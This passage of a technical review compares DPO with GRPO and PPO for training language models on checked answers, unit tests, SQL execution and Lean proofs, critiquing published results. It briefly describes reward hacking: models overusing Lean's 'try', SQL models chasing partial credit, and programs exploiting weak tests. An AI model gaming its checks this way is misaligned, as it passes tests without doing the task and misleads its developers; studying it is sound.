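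The models learned little from GRPO, even on the problems they trained on. When Verma and Ravindran sampled from the Qwen model to collect pairs, 40.3% of its attempts were correct before GRPO and 44.6% after 1,000 updates. GRPO also raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by at most 1.7 points on MATH-500, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues raised the same model by almost 11 points with larger groups, a longer limit and far more problems.

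G2D at $K = 1000$ runs 1,000 updates of two-response GRPO, then collects pairs and trains with DPO, so it should take longer than 1,000 GRPO updates alone. But the reported times are 20.8 GPU-hours for G2D and 26.6 for GRPO, which means the GRPO updates can't have run at the same speed in both.

Even at the faster speed, DPO itself accounts for less of the time saved than it seems to. Plain offline DPO drew 12,000 responses and trained on the pairs in 2.2 hours. With the listed batch settings, two-response GRPO generates at most 32 responses per update, or 32,000 in 1,000 updates. That is less than three times as many responses as DPO drew, and they were shorter, but the updates took more than eight times as long. The likely reason is that GRPO generated responses a few at a time, and faster generation software would reduce that time for GRPO too.

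Verma and Ravindran limit their conclusions to their own GRPO settings, token limits and models, and say that more tuning might narrow the gap. They present the result as evidence about the quality of sampled responses when resources are scarce, and say it does not settle how offline training compares with fully optimised online training.

### Learning to finish within the limit

A weak GRPO run explains why GRPO lost, but not how DPO gained 7 to 13 points on Qwen from about 700 pairs. One possible reason is that the untrained model's score on MATH-500, 49.1%, was unusually low. Gao and colleagues measured 75.3% for the same model on the full MATH test set, and Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning*, measured 72.8%. MATH-500 is a sample of the same kind of problem, so the choice of problems can hardly explain a gap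 of more than 20 points. Even the best G2D model scored ten points below the untrained model's score elsewhere.

A short response limit during testing would produce such a low score. Verma and Ravindran don't state the limit they used. If it was close to the 512 tokens allowed for Qwen's pairs, many sound solutions would have been cut off. DPO would then have taught the model to finish within the limit, since every chosen response had reached its answer within 512 tokens and some rejected ones had not. One published pair uses a problem about how many chairs a school should remove before an assembly. The rejected response confuses empty seats with surplus chairs, then breaks off without giving a final answer, so the pair teaches the model to finish as well as to reason correctly.

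The other results fit this explanation. The untrained Llama scored 45.8%, close to the 47.4% that Lanchantin and colleagues measured, and offline DPO added only 1.3 points. On GSM8K, where solutions are short, all the Qwen models, including the untrained one, scored between 90.4% and 91.5%. But GRPO's 384-token limit should also have trained the model to write short solutions, and GRPO gained little. Testing all the models again with a limit of several thousand tokens would show how much of DPO's gain remains.

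In the study by Li, Zhuang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started from a normal score and gained much less. They used a rule-based answer check as the reward for both GRPO and ETO, an iterative form of online DPO. ETO raised accuracy on MATH from 72.8% to 73.2%, and GRPO raised it to 74.2%. On GSM8K, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ETO scored 81.5% and GRPO 83.6%. They also trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on 1,000 very hard problems, where ETO led by 1.9 points on Qwen and GRPO led by 1.2 points on Llama. With a majority vote over ten responses, each method led in two of the four comparisons. Both methods trained on fresh samples, and neither had a lead close to G2D's 10.8 points.

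### How evenly right and wrong answers mix

Verma and Ravindran explain G2D's peak at $K = 150$ by the quality of the pairs. They measured it in two ways, both using $p$, the share of right responses in a group of eight. One is the proportion of mixed groups in the middle band, where three, four or five responses are right. The other is the average over mixed groups of

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

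This entropy describes the verdicts on a problem, not the model's choice of tokens. It equals 1 when half the responses are right and 0.54 when only one of the eight is.

| $K$ (Qwen) | Mixed groups, % | Middle band, % | Mean entropy | MATH-500, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.2 | 33.9 | 0.761 | 56.2 |
| 150 | 46.1 | 36.3 | 0.770 | 62.4 |
| 300 | 46.2 | 32.8 | 0.756 | 59.2 |
| 500 | 46.8 | 33.5 | 0.756 | 58.5 |
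| 700 | 46.4 | 34.9 | 0.765 | 56.4 |
| 1000 | 45.3 | 32.9 | 0.751 | 57.6 |

Verma and Ravindran report correlations with MATH-500 accuracy of 0.02 for the share of mixed groups, 0.25 for entropy and 0.37 for the middle band. The averages in the table instead give −0.30, 0.40 and 0.49. Neither set supports the explanation, because with six points a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. The positive correlations for entropy and the middle band also depend on a single run, $K = 150$. Without it, they become −0.63 and −0.75.

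The differences in mixing are also tiny. At $K = 150$, about 251 problems fell in the middle band, compared with 240 at $K = 0$. An extra 11 evenly split problems are unlikely to explain a 6.2-point gain. The share of mixed groups hardly changed, which is evidence against Verma and Ravindran's suggestion that long GRPO training makes many problems too easy to yield pairs and leaves mostly hard ones. The DPO loss doesn't favour balanced groups either, since a pair's initial weight doesn't depend on the rest of its group.

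They also argue that the number of pairs doesn't matter, because cutting the pairs at $K = 0$ from 708 to 680 lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. Removing 4% of the data is too small a change to test this. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 had a much larger effect on the supply of pairs, increasing the share of problems with mixed groups from 23.3% to 47.2% without extra sampling.

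### GRPO and offline DPO in shared software

Li built OXRL, a framework in which 51 training methods share code for loading models, handling data and testing. This removes the software differences that complicate the comparisons on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Li trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models of four sizes on GSM8K and formed preference pairs from the models' own responses. The GRPO variant, SGRPO, sampled four responses per prompt and had no KL penalty.

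The table includes three other offline methods. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, KTO learns from single responses labelled good or bad, and SimPO, which Xu and colleagues also tried, uses a loss without a reference model. Supervised fine-tuning trained on the reference solutions. Li tested all the models on GSM8K and five of the 1.5-billion-parameter (1.5B) models on MATH. For the 7B models, the last two columns give GSM8K accuracy under two rules for reading answers.

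| Training | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | – | 75.8 | – |
| Supervised | 54.4 | 27.0 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 26.5 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 26.6 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 26.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| SGRPO | 58.0 | 26.6 | – | – |

SGRPO's 8.9-point lead over DPO at 1.5B is much larger than the standard deviation over three training runs, which was about 0.6 points for each method. But SGRPO differed from DPO in both its loss and its use of fresh responses. Li also lists a method labelled online DPO, which scored 48.4%. This method probably generated no new responses, because it ran on one GPU for less than half an hour, like the offline methods, while SGRPO needed two GPUs for 84 minutes. In Meta's experiment, online DPO matched GRPO and offline DPO fell behind, so SGRPO's lead is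 more likely to come from fresh responses than from its loss.

SGRPO used 2.8 GPU-hours, compared with 0.33 for DPO training. At 0.5B, the extra sampling did not help, and SGRPO scored 32.5% against 34.0% for DPO. Two other GRPO variants did far worse at 1.5B. One scored 39.6% after one epoch, and the other, which had numerical failures, scored 5.2%. The choice of GRPO variant therefore mattered more than the choice between SGRPO and DPO, even within the same software.

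The five methods scored within 0.54 points of one another on MATH. With 5,000 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so these scores are a tie. They don't show that DPO and GRPO would tie after training on MATH, because Li trained all the models on GSM8K. Li gives no MATH score for the untrained model, and training may have changed MATH accuracy very little.

Li's main claim is that the ranking of methods reverses as models grow, with SimPO last at 1.5B and first at 7B. The reversal involves only offline preference methods and supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how GRPO compares with DPO. Each online run needed two GPUs, and Li ran none at 3B or 7B, which Li lists as a limitation.

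### When the checker can't find the answer

The reversal also depends on the scoring method. Strict matching accepts an answer only in the expected format, while flexible extraction looks for a number elsewhere in the response. Under flexible extraction, DPO ranks first at 7B and SimPO falls to fourth of the five trained models. Li therefore attributes the reversal largely to format and suggests that training without a reference model helps a large model learn the expected format.

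The first DPO run raised the 3B model's score under strict matching from 10.7% to 16.5% but lowered its score under flexible extraction from 62.9% to 42.9%. A developer who saw only the strict score would conclude that DPO had improved the model, when its answers had become much less accurate.

At 1.5B, the offline methods' scores under the two rules differed by at most 1.4 points. Li gives no flexible score for SGRPO or for the untrained 1.5B model, so we can't tell how much of SGRPO's 26.8-point gain came from format. The same doubt applies to the 7B scores, because Verma and Ravindran measured 90.9% on GSM8K for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is 15 points above Li's figure and higher than the score of any 7B model Li trained. The rankings in both studies may therefore partly reflect how well each method recovered accuracy the model already had under other test conditions.

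### Comparisons with equal updates or equal sampling

Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, ran offline DPO and GRPO at 7B and above, but on a different task. They trained models to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five without running any of them. The reward depended on whether the choice was right, and all methods made the same number of updates. On-policy GRPO beat offline DPO by 23.3 points at 1.5B, but by only 6.7 at 14B. A version of GRPO that made several updates on each batch of responses averaged 75.3% at 14B, compared with 80.5% for the on-policy version. Training on older samples therefore lowered GRPO's average nearly as much as switching to offline DPO did.

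Formatting failures inflated the gap between DPO and GRPO at the smallest model size. The 1.5B DPO model gave a readable answer only 43% of the time and scored 21%, below the 32% expected from guessing. About half of its readable answers must have been right, whereas GRPO averaged 44% overall. At 14B, DPO gave readable answers much more reliably, and each update cost about a fifth as much as GRPO's, including creating the pairs. A developer on a small budget could reasonably accept losing 6.7 points for that saving.

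*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, October 2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The experiment has no DPO run, but it tests the value of fresh sampling more directly than G2D or OXRL. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on counting problems with a single integer answer. Each method drew 19,200 responses to the same 100 prompts. GRPO drew them over 300 updates, while rejection sampling drew them all from the model before training and kept the correct ones. Averaged over three training runs, GRPO finished 8.4 points ahead on easy prompts and 9.2 ahead on mixed ones, even though Chaudhry tuned only the rejection-sampling runs.

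Chaudhry also ran rejection sampling on a third set of prompts, drawing new responses in each of three rounds. This narrowed GRPO's 10.9-point lead with those prompts by 3.2 points. The rest of the lead could come from GRPO's more frequent sampling or from its use of wrong responses. Offline and iterative DPO runs would help separate these causes, since DPO also learns from wrong responses.

Unlike Verma and Ravindran, Chaudhry measured how much truncation could have affected the result. GRPO still led by 6.0 to 7.8 points when Chaudhry counted every truncated response as right for rejection sampling and wrong for GRPO. Chaudhry also ran GRPO once with a reward for stating an explicit answer within the limit, whether or not it was right. Average accuracy over eight sampled responses rose from 42.5% to 60.3%, which was more than half of the gain from GRPO with the real checker on the same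 prompts. But with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.7%. A reward that ignores correctness can therefore produce a large apparent gain in mathematics when the model often fails to state its answer before training.

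## Training on unit tests and other execution checks

Checkers for programs, database queries and formal proofs run or compile the model's work, whereas an answer matcher checks only the end of a response. Developers have used both DPO and policy gradients with execution checks, but rarely under equal conditions.

### Code Llama on programming contests

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), an early comparison by Xu, Fu and colleagues, is often cited as evidence that DPO fails at code. Its main model was Code Llama 34B, and its problems came from CodeContests and from APPS, which has introductory, interview and competition levels.

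Xu, Fu and colleagues used the unit-test result as the reward for PPO. For DPO, they sampled five programs per problem and paired one that passed the tests with one that failed. If none passed, they used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response.

On APPS, a problem counted as solved if any of five programs passed. PPO solved about 44% of introductory problems, 18% of interview problems and 9% of competition problems. Iterative DPO solved about 34%, 9% and 4%, only slightly more than the untrained model solved with a few examples in its prompt.

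On CodeContests, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and could submit ten. PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, compared with 16.4% for DeepMind's 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode. Supervised fine-tuning solved about 15%, iterative DPO about 3%, and offline DPO none. The test set has 165 problems, so PPO's lead over supervised fine-tuning is about 12 problems, or 1.7 standard errors. Iterative DPO solved about 20 fewer problems than supervised fine-tuning, a gap far too large to be explained by chance.

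### Probability that moves outside the data

Xu, Fu and colleagues explain DPO's failure with an example that has only three possible answers. The reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ a probability of 0.5 each and $y_3$ a probability of zero. The data contain one pair, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$. Because the two reference probabilities are equal, they cancel, and the DPO loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1)}{\pi_\theta(y_2)}\right)$$

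This approaches its minimum as $\pi_\theta(y_2)$ goes to zero, however the remaining probability is divided between $y_1$ and $y_3$, as long as $y_1$ keeps some. In their example, DPO ends with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 for $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, so the model nearly always gives an answer that was not in the data and that the reference model would not give.

PPO avoids this because its KL penalty covers everything the policy generates. Any probability on $y_3$ would make the penalty infinite. Real language models give every response some probability, so in practice the penalty is large but finite. Unit tests also protect PPO, because once $y_3$ becomes common, PPO samples it, runs it and gives it no reward if it fails.

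Iterative DPO also has that second protection, but only while right answers are common enough to be sampled. With probabilities of 0.1 for $y_1$ and 0.9 for $y_3$, five new samples include both responses 41% of the time, and the next round can then use $y_3$ as a rejected response. If the probability of $y_1$ had fallen to 0.001, the chance of sampling both would be 0.5%.

Hard programming problems are close to the second case. Even after PPO training, the model solved only 9% of the APPS competition problems within five attempts. If the training problems at that level were about as hard, the model could write both the correct and the incorrect program in a pair for fewer than one in ten of them. The others needed a solution from the dataset as the chosen response. The two programs in such a pair differ in style as well as correctness, so the model can lower the loss by making its own style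 less likely, without learning to write a correct program. This may be why a method that drew new samples still did so badly.

### How fair the 2024 test was

PPO trained for 16 epochs on code and DPO for one. Xu, Fu and colleagues don't report how many rounds of iterative DPO they ran on code, but they ran four on a chat-safety task. So the experiment doesn't show how well iterative DPO would do with many rounds and larger groups. More epochs on the same pairs would probably not have helped, because one epoch of offline DPO already left the model unable to solve any CodeContests problems.

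PPO also had the benefit of careful tuning. Xu, Fu and colleagues found that three settings mattered:

- Batches of at least 512 responses. Going from 64 to 512 raised the pass rate on APPS by about 10%.
- Advantage normalisation, which rescales the advantages in a batch to a common mean and spread.
- A reference model that slowly follows the policy, as an exponential moving average of its weights.

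The third setting resembles the moving reference that kept online DPO stable in Meta's mathematics experiment. For DPO, they recommend starting with supervised fine-tuning on the accepted answers, labelling carefully, and training over repeated rounds of fresh answers. The next experiment followed most of that advice, with much better results.

### DPO on database queries

In text-to-SQL, a model turns a question such as "which school had the highest average reading score?" into a query in SQL, the standard database language. The checker runs the query and compares its result with that of a reference query, so a query written differently from the reference can still pass. The usual benchmarks are BIRD and Spider.

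Zhai, Xu and colleagues at the data company Snowflake (*ExCoT*, 2025) used this check to train two models with DPO. GPT-4o first wrote up to 32 reasoned solutions to each question. The researchers fine-tuned both models on the correct solutions, then ran one round of DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect ones. Two more rounds used up to 32 new solutions per question from the model being trained. The table gives the percentage of correct queries after each stage.

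| Stage | Llama-3.1-70B, BIRD | Llama-3.1-70B, Spider | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, BIRD | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Spider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SQL training | 57.4 | 78.8 | 58.9 | 79.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 58.1 | 81.4 | 59.7 | 81.2 |
| DPO on GPT-4o's pairs | 66.3 | 82.5 | 66.2 | 84.0 |
| Two rounds on the model's own pairs | 68.5 | 86.6 | 68.3 | 85.1 |

On BIRD, most of the gain came from the round of training on another model's solutions. When Zhai and colleagues replaced it with a third round on Llama's own solutions, the final score was 1.4 points lower, at 67.1%. BIRD's development set has 1,534 questions, so this difference could be chance, but training on the other model's solutions did no harm here.

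The contrast with Code Llama may come from how the pairs were built. GPT-4o wrote both responses in each borrowed pair, so style did little to indicate which was correct. The model had also just been fine-tuned on GPT-4o's correct solutions, which made the chosen responses fairly probable before DPO began.

The choice of pairs also mattered. With GPT-4o's solutions, pairing the correct and incorrect queries that differed most gave 66.3% on BIRD, compared with 64.1% for random pairs and 62.0% for the most similar pairs. With the model's own solutions, the most similar pairs did best, but the three strategies scored within a point of one another.

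Iterative DPO can make a rare success more common. On one BIRD question, GPT-4o failed in all 32 attempts, while the Llama model succeeded in one of 32 after the first DPO round and five after the second. But the number of usable pairs fell from over 2,000 at the supervised stage to about 560 in a third round on the model's own solutions, and accuracy gains shrank with it.

### GRPO on the same task

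Two months later, Snowflake published a successor trained with GRPO, *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Training sampled 16 responses per question and gave each query a reward of 1 if it returned the right result, 0.1 if it ran but returned the wrong result, and 0 otherwise. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 70.5% on BIRD's development set and 71.8% on its hidden test set, compared with 68.3% and 68.2% for the ExCoT model of the same size.

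This result doesn't establish that GRPO is better. Three researchers worked on both projects, but the GRPO model also had a different starting point, additional synthetic training questions and a new prompt. Yao and colleagues measured several of these changes on BIRD's development set.

| Starting model | Training | BIRD, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | PPO | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | GRPO, batch | 64.9 |
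| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | GRPO, online | 66.6 |
| OmniSQL-32B | GRPO, online | 67.9 |
| OmniSQL-32B | GRPO, online, with a modified OmniSQL prompt | 70.5 |

Other researchers had already fine-tuned OmniSQL-32B on SQL. The third row is the closest match to ExCoT's Qwen model, and its score of 66.6% is 1.7 points below the DPO result. GRPO moved ahead only after Yao and colleagues changed the starting model and the prompt, which together added 3.9 points. The third row isn't a fair test of GRPO either, because ExCoT also learned from GPT-4o's worked solutions. Snowflake's results therefore don't establish which algorithm is better.

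Changing the prompt can raise a model's score without any training. Yao and colleagues raised the untrained Llama-3.1-70B from the 57.4% that ExCoT reported to 65.1% by using OmniSQL's prompt. Measured from that score, ExCoT's gain falls from 11.1 points to 3.4. Part of the improvement may therefore be ability that a better test would have revealed before training, as with the mathematics models whose answers a checker could not extract.

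Two comparisons within the GRPO project are less confounded. Online training, in which the model keeps writing and running new queries, beat batch training by 1.7 points. GRPO beat PPO by 1.9 points, though Yao and colleagues caution that they did not tune PPO thoroughly.

The methods differ more in compute than in scores. The final GRPO run took up to 2.5 days on 64 H100 GPUs, or about 3,800 GPU-hours. Zhai and colleagues report 160 GPU-hours for DPO and 448 for each supervised stage. They don't say whether the DPO figure includes generating the solutions, and it excludes the use of GPT-4o.

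Other groups have continued to use reinforcement learning. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model from Databricks reached 73.56% on BIRD's test set using only BIRD's training data and verifiable rewards.

### Proofs checked in Lean

Lean is a programming language for mathematics whose compiler accepts a proof only if every step follows. In *Goedel-Prover*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied offline DPO and online GRPO to a model they had fine-tuned to write complete Lean proofs. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison on an execution check, because both methods used the same starting model and compiler.

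For DPO, Lin and colleagues chose 30,000 problems that the model had solved in one to four of 16 attempts, and randomly picked one correct and one incorrect proof for each. For GRPO, they used problems that the model had solved in up to half of the attempts, and had it write 16 new proofs per problem during training. They tested the models on the 244 test problems of miniF2F, which come mainly from school mathematics and competitions. They gave the models either 32 or 3,200 attempts at each problem, and counted it as solved if at least one proof compiled.

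| Training | Solved in 32 attempts, % | Solved in 3,200 attempts, % | Average proof length | Uses of `try` per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 57.5 | 62.7 | 298 | 1.50 |
| Offline DPO | 60.3 | 64.6 | 486 | 10.89 |
| Offline DPO, shortest correct proof chosen | 59.8 | 63.1 | 308 | 1.11 |
| GRPO | 60.5 | 63.1 | 355 | 5.16 |

DPO and GRPO tied at 32 attempts, since the 0.2-point difference between them is less than one problem. At 3,200 attempts, DPO solved about four more problems than GRPO, which is too small a difference to rank them.

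The two methods in this table trained on different problems. Lin and colleagues also ran GRPO on 30,000 problems chosen by DPO's rule, and it solved 58.2%. Offline DPO was 2.1 points ahead with the same selection rule, and GRPO caught up only when it trained on more and easier problems. The 2.1-point difference is about five test problems and comes from single training runs, so it doesn't show that DPO was better. But offline DPO showed no sign of the large deficit it had in Meta's experiment. This may be because the model's supervised fine-tuning had already used a large set of correct proofs, which earlier provers had built up over several rounds, leaving less for either method to add.

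Both methods also taught the model to overuse `try`, which in Lean attempts a step and continues whether or not it works. A proof can therefore include many useless attempts and still compile. DPO raised the use of `try` sevenfold and GRPO more than threefold. Choosing the shortest correct proof for each DPO pair removed the habit. Lean rejects false proofs, but it doesn't test whether a proof is sensible or quick to check.

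During GRPO training, the average reward kept rising after the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts had levelled off, so the model was becoming more reliable on problems it could already solve. The successor, *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025), combined supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and averaging of model weights. Its 32-billion-parameter version solved 88.1% of miniF2F problems within 32 attempts, but this result doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

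### Later comparisons on code

In *Afterburner*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2025) used DPO and GRPO to train models to make programs run faster and use less memory. At test time, each model revised a program repeatedly, and a sandbox measured every version. The DPO model's gains soon levelled off, while the GRPO model kept improving over successive revisions. The share of its programs that passed all tests rose from 47% to 62%, and its likelihood of beating human submissions on efficiency rose from 31% to 45%.

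Du and colleagues attribute the difference to GRPO's interaction with the sandbox, but their two models had little in common besides the task. The DPO model trained on 90,864 examples built from stored solutions ranked by efficiency. The GRPO model trained on its own programs for 984 problems, with rewards for format, correctness and efficiency. Before GRPO, it also had brief supervised training on responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which taught it to reason before writing code. The experiment shows that the whole GRPO recipe worked better than offline DPO on this task, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the GRPO loss.

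None of these experiments compares online DPO with GRPO on code using the same unit tests, and there may be no published comparison. *Improving HPC Code Generation Capability of LLMs via Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained on measured running times and rejected DPO because it relies on pairs collected in advance. Only offline DPO has that limitation; a developer could time new programs in each round and pair a fast one with a slow one. Meta found that online DPO and GRPO tied on mathematics, so a similar result on code is plausible. Code problems with very few successes would be a harder test, because iterative DPO failed on such problems in 2024.

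### Partial credit

Unit tests can give a finer score than pass or fail. *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (2026), for example, builds its reward from the share of tests a program passes. GRPO can use the size of such a score, whereas standard DPO uses only which of two programs scored higher.

Suppose four programs pass ten, nine, five and none of ten tests. Their rewards are 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0, with a mean of 0.6. Without division by the standard deviation, GRPO's advantages are +0.4, +0.3, −0.1 and −0.6. The second program is wrong, but GRPO reinforces it three-quarters as strongly as the first. DPO can form six pairs from the same programs. Averaging over all six at zero margin with $\beta = 0.1$ gives coefficients of +0.025, +0.008, −0.008 and −0.025. These are equally spaced, so the one-test gap between the first two programs counts as much as the five-test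 gap between the last two.

Partial credit also makes more problems usable, because both methods can compare programs that all fail but pass different numbers of tests. Without partial credit, a developer usually discards such a problem, as *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) does when all programs get the same score. Another remedy is to make successes more frequent before training. *Selective Left-Shift* (2026) does this for less common programming languages by first teaching the model their syntax. Yao and colleagues kept only synthetic SQL questions that an earlier model had answered correctly at least once in ten attempts. For their 14-billion-parameter model, adding the unfiltered questions lowered BIRD accuracy from 64.9% to 64.6%, while adding the filtered ones raised it to 66.5%.

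GRPO can use the size of the score, but so far this has not brought much benefit. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared a reward equal to the share of tests passed with a pass-or-fail reward. With GRPO on Qwen3-4B, the pass-or-fail reward did better on all 12 reported scores, by 1 to 3 points. On a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the two rewards gave results within 0.3 points of each other at the smallest number of attempts, and pass-or-fail was ahead at larger numbers. The sets of training problems that the 7-billion-parameter model could solve under the two rewards differed by only 97 problems.

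Yao and colleagues likewise found that finer rewards made their SQL models "lazy", producing queries that got easy partial credit instead of fully correct ones. GRPO's division by the standard deviation could contribute to this. If one query in a group of four gets 0.1 for running and the others get nothing, its advantage is +1.73, the same as a fully correct query would get among three failures. The division removes the difference between small and large rewards whenever all the nonzero rewards in a group are equal. DPO has the same weakness if it forms pairs from such groups, because a pair's initial weight doesn't depend on the size of the reward gap.

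### Tests that accept wrong programs

Unit tests tend to err by accepting wrong programs, and this does the most damage on hard problems. Suppose 2% of wrong programs pass a weak set of tests. If the model solves a problem half the time, about 2% of the accepted programs are wrong. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, about two-thirds of the accepted programs are wrong, because wrong programs far outnumber correct ones.

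When the tests accept a wrong program, DPO uses it as the chosen response and GRPO gives it a positive advantage. With eight responses, that advantage is 2.65 if it is the only program accepted, compared with 1 if half are accepted. Neither loss can correct the mistake, and drawing new samples can make it worse, because a program that exploits a gap in the tests becomes more common and passes again in the next round.

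SQL execution checks can also pass wrong answers, because when the reference query returns an empty result, any wrong query that returns nothing counts as correct. Yao and colleagues removed about 1,400 of BIRD's 9,428 training questions and 1,700 of Spider's 8,659 because they had this problem or were slow.

*CodeContests+* (2025) introduced improved unit tests for competition problems and measured their effect on training. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with DAPO, giving a program +1 if it passed every test and −1 otherwise. Training with the better tests led to higher accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, averaged over 15 responses per problem. The paper did not repeat the experiment with DPO, so whether training on preference pairs makes a model more or less vulnerable to weak tests remains unmeasured.

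## How old the samples may be in policy-gradient training

In Meta's mathematics runs, DPO lost no measurable accuracy with responses up to 99 updates old, but the runs didn't test GRPO on old responses. In theory, old responses should harm GRPO more than DPO, because a policy gradient averages over responses from the current policy, while the DPO loss can use pairs from any source. An experiment from 2024 supported this, but it used a learned reward model instead of a checker. Since then, several groups have trained on old responses with checkers.

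### What lag does to a policy gradient

Importance sampling corrects for the difference between the current policy and $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the version that wrote the responses, by multiplying each response's contribution to the gradient by

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y|x)} = \prod_t \rho_t$$

Weighting each response by the product of its tokens' probability ratios, new policy over old, gives the right gradient on average, but the product makes the estimate noisy. If each token becomes 1% more probable, a 1,000-token response gets a weight of about 21,000.

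A common measure of this noise is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which is roughly the number of equally weighted responses that would be as informative. Suppose lag changes each token's log-probability by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05, or about 5% of the probability. The effective sample size is then about 78% of the actual number for responses of 100 tokens, 8% for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% for 4,000 tokens. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a few responses dominated each update when the data was old, and that a collapsing effective sample size reliably predicted the extra noise, on mathematics, reasoning and tool-use tasks.

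PPO and GRPO avoid the product by giving each token only its own ratio $\rho_t$. This keeps the weights moderate but leaves a bias, because $\rho_t$ does not include how likely the current policy is to write the text before that token. Clipping then discards some tokens, and it discards more as the policy moves away from the version that wrote the responses, because more ratios cross the limits.

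Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured this loss in *Prosperity Before Collapse*. On Qwen2.5-32B, GRPO clipped 0.05% of tokens with fresh responses and 1.22% with responses at least 256 updates old. Although this share is small, the clipped tokens were mostly ones where the model had been uncertain what to write next. Words that often begin a step of reasoning, such as "First", "Thus" and "simplify", were among the most frequently clipped.

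When Zheng and colleagues removed clipping, the model at first learned much faster from old responses, sometimes as fast as from fresh ones, but training later collapsed. The old responses therefore still contained useful information that clipping had been discarding. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* found the same early improvement after widening the clipping range from 0.8–1.2 to 0–5. It traced the collapse to wrong responses containing a token that had become very improbable under the current policy. The policy would now hardly ever generate the text after such a token, and training on that text destabilised the model.

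### Why the DPO loss needs no ratio

DPO compares two given responses, and the checker's result for each stays the same however old they are. The loss doesn't estimate an average over the current policy's responses, so it needs no correction for responses sampled from an older policy.

The probability ratio still appears in the DPO loss when the developer refreshes the reference model together with the generating copy, as Meta did. The reference is then $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and the log-ratios in the margin are $\log w(y)$ for the two responses. But they act through the factor $\sigma(-m)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, so no single response can dominate the update. Suppose the chosen response has become $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable as when it was generated, and the rejected one hasn't changed. Importance sampling would multiply the chosen response's contribution by 22,000.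 In DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 1 and the factor falls from 0.5 to 0.27.

The same property means that DPO keeps training on responses that the policy now rarely produces. If both responses in a pair have become $e^{10}$ times less probable, importance sampling reduces their weights almost to zero, but DPO's margin is still zero, so the pair keeps its full weight. Training on it does little for accuracy because the policy now makes other mistakes, which can't appear as rejected responses until someone draws new samples. This is probably one reason offline DPO fell behind in Meta's experiment.

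### The 2024 comparison of losses

*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared several losses at increasing lags. The policy, Pythia 410M, wrote summaries of up to 128 tokens for Reddit posts. A learned reward model scored them during training, and a larger one judged the final results. The policy generated enough responses for $N$ updates at a time, so the lag ranged from 0 to $N - 1$ updates. Each run made 256 updates, so with $N = 64$ the policy wrote new summaries only four times.

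With fresh responses, PPO did best. It did almost as well with $N = 2$, but its win rate fell steadily as $N$ grew. RLOO, a policy gradient whose baseline is the average reward of the other responses to the prompt, also lost much of its performance. Online DPO kept far more of its performance and was the only method that learned a reasonable amount with $N = 64$. As a control, Noukhovitch and colleagues fine-tuned the model on only the better of two summaries. This also did badly with old samples, which suggests that DPO's robustness comes from contrasting two responses.

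Lag may have slowed PPO's progress more than it lowered the win rate PPO could reach. When Noukhovitch and colleagues plotted win rate against distance from the starting model, PPO runs at every lag fell on the same curve, but the lagged runs had not moved as far along it and might have caught up with more training. Noukhovitch and colleagues also list one learning rate for PPO, RLOO and online DPO, so a method that needed smaller steps to cope with old data didn't get them.

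PPO performed about as well when its samples were one update old. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chatbot, again with a learned reward model, and ran generation and training at the same time on different GPUs. PPO's win rate against human-written answers was 52.6%, compared with 53.0% when generation and training alternated. Online DPO's win rate was 57.2% in both setups.

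Their only experiment with a checker also used a lag of one. They trained Rho-1B, a small mathematics model, on GSM8K with a reward of 1 for an answer that matched exactly. For each problem, online DPO sampled four solutions and trained on the best and the worst.

| Training on GSM8K | Accuracy, % | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 40.3 | – |
| RLOO, fresh responses | 50.0 | 385 |
| Online DPO, fresh responses | 52.2 | 218 |
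| Online DPO, one update old | 52.6 | 129 |

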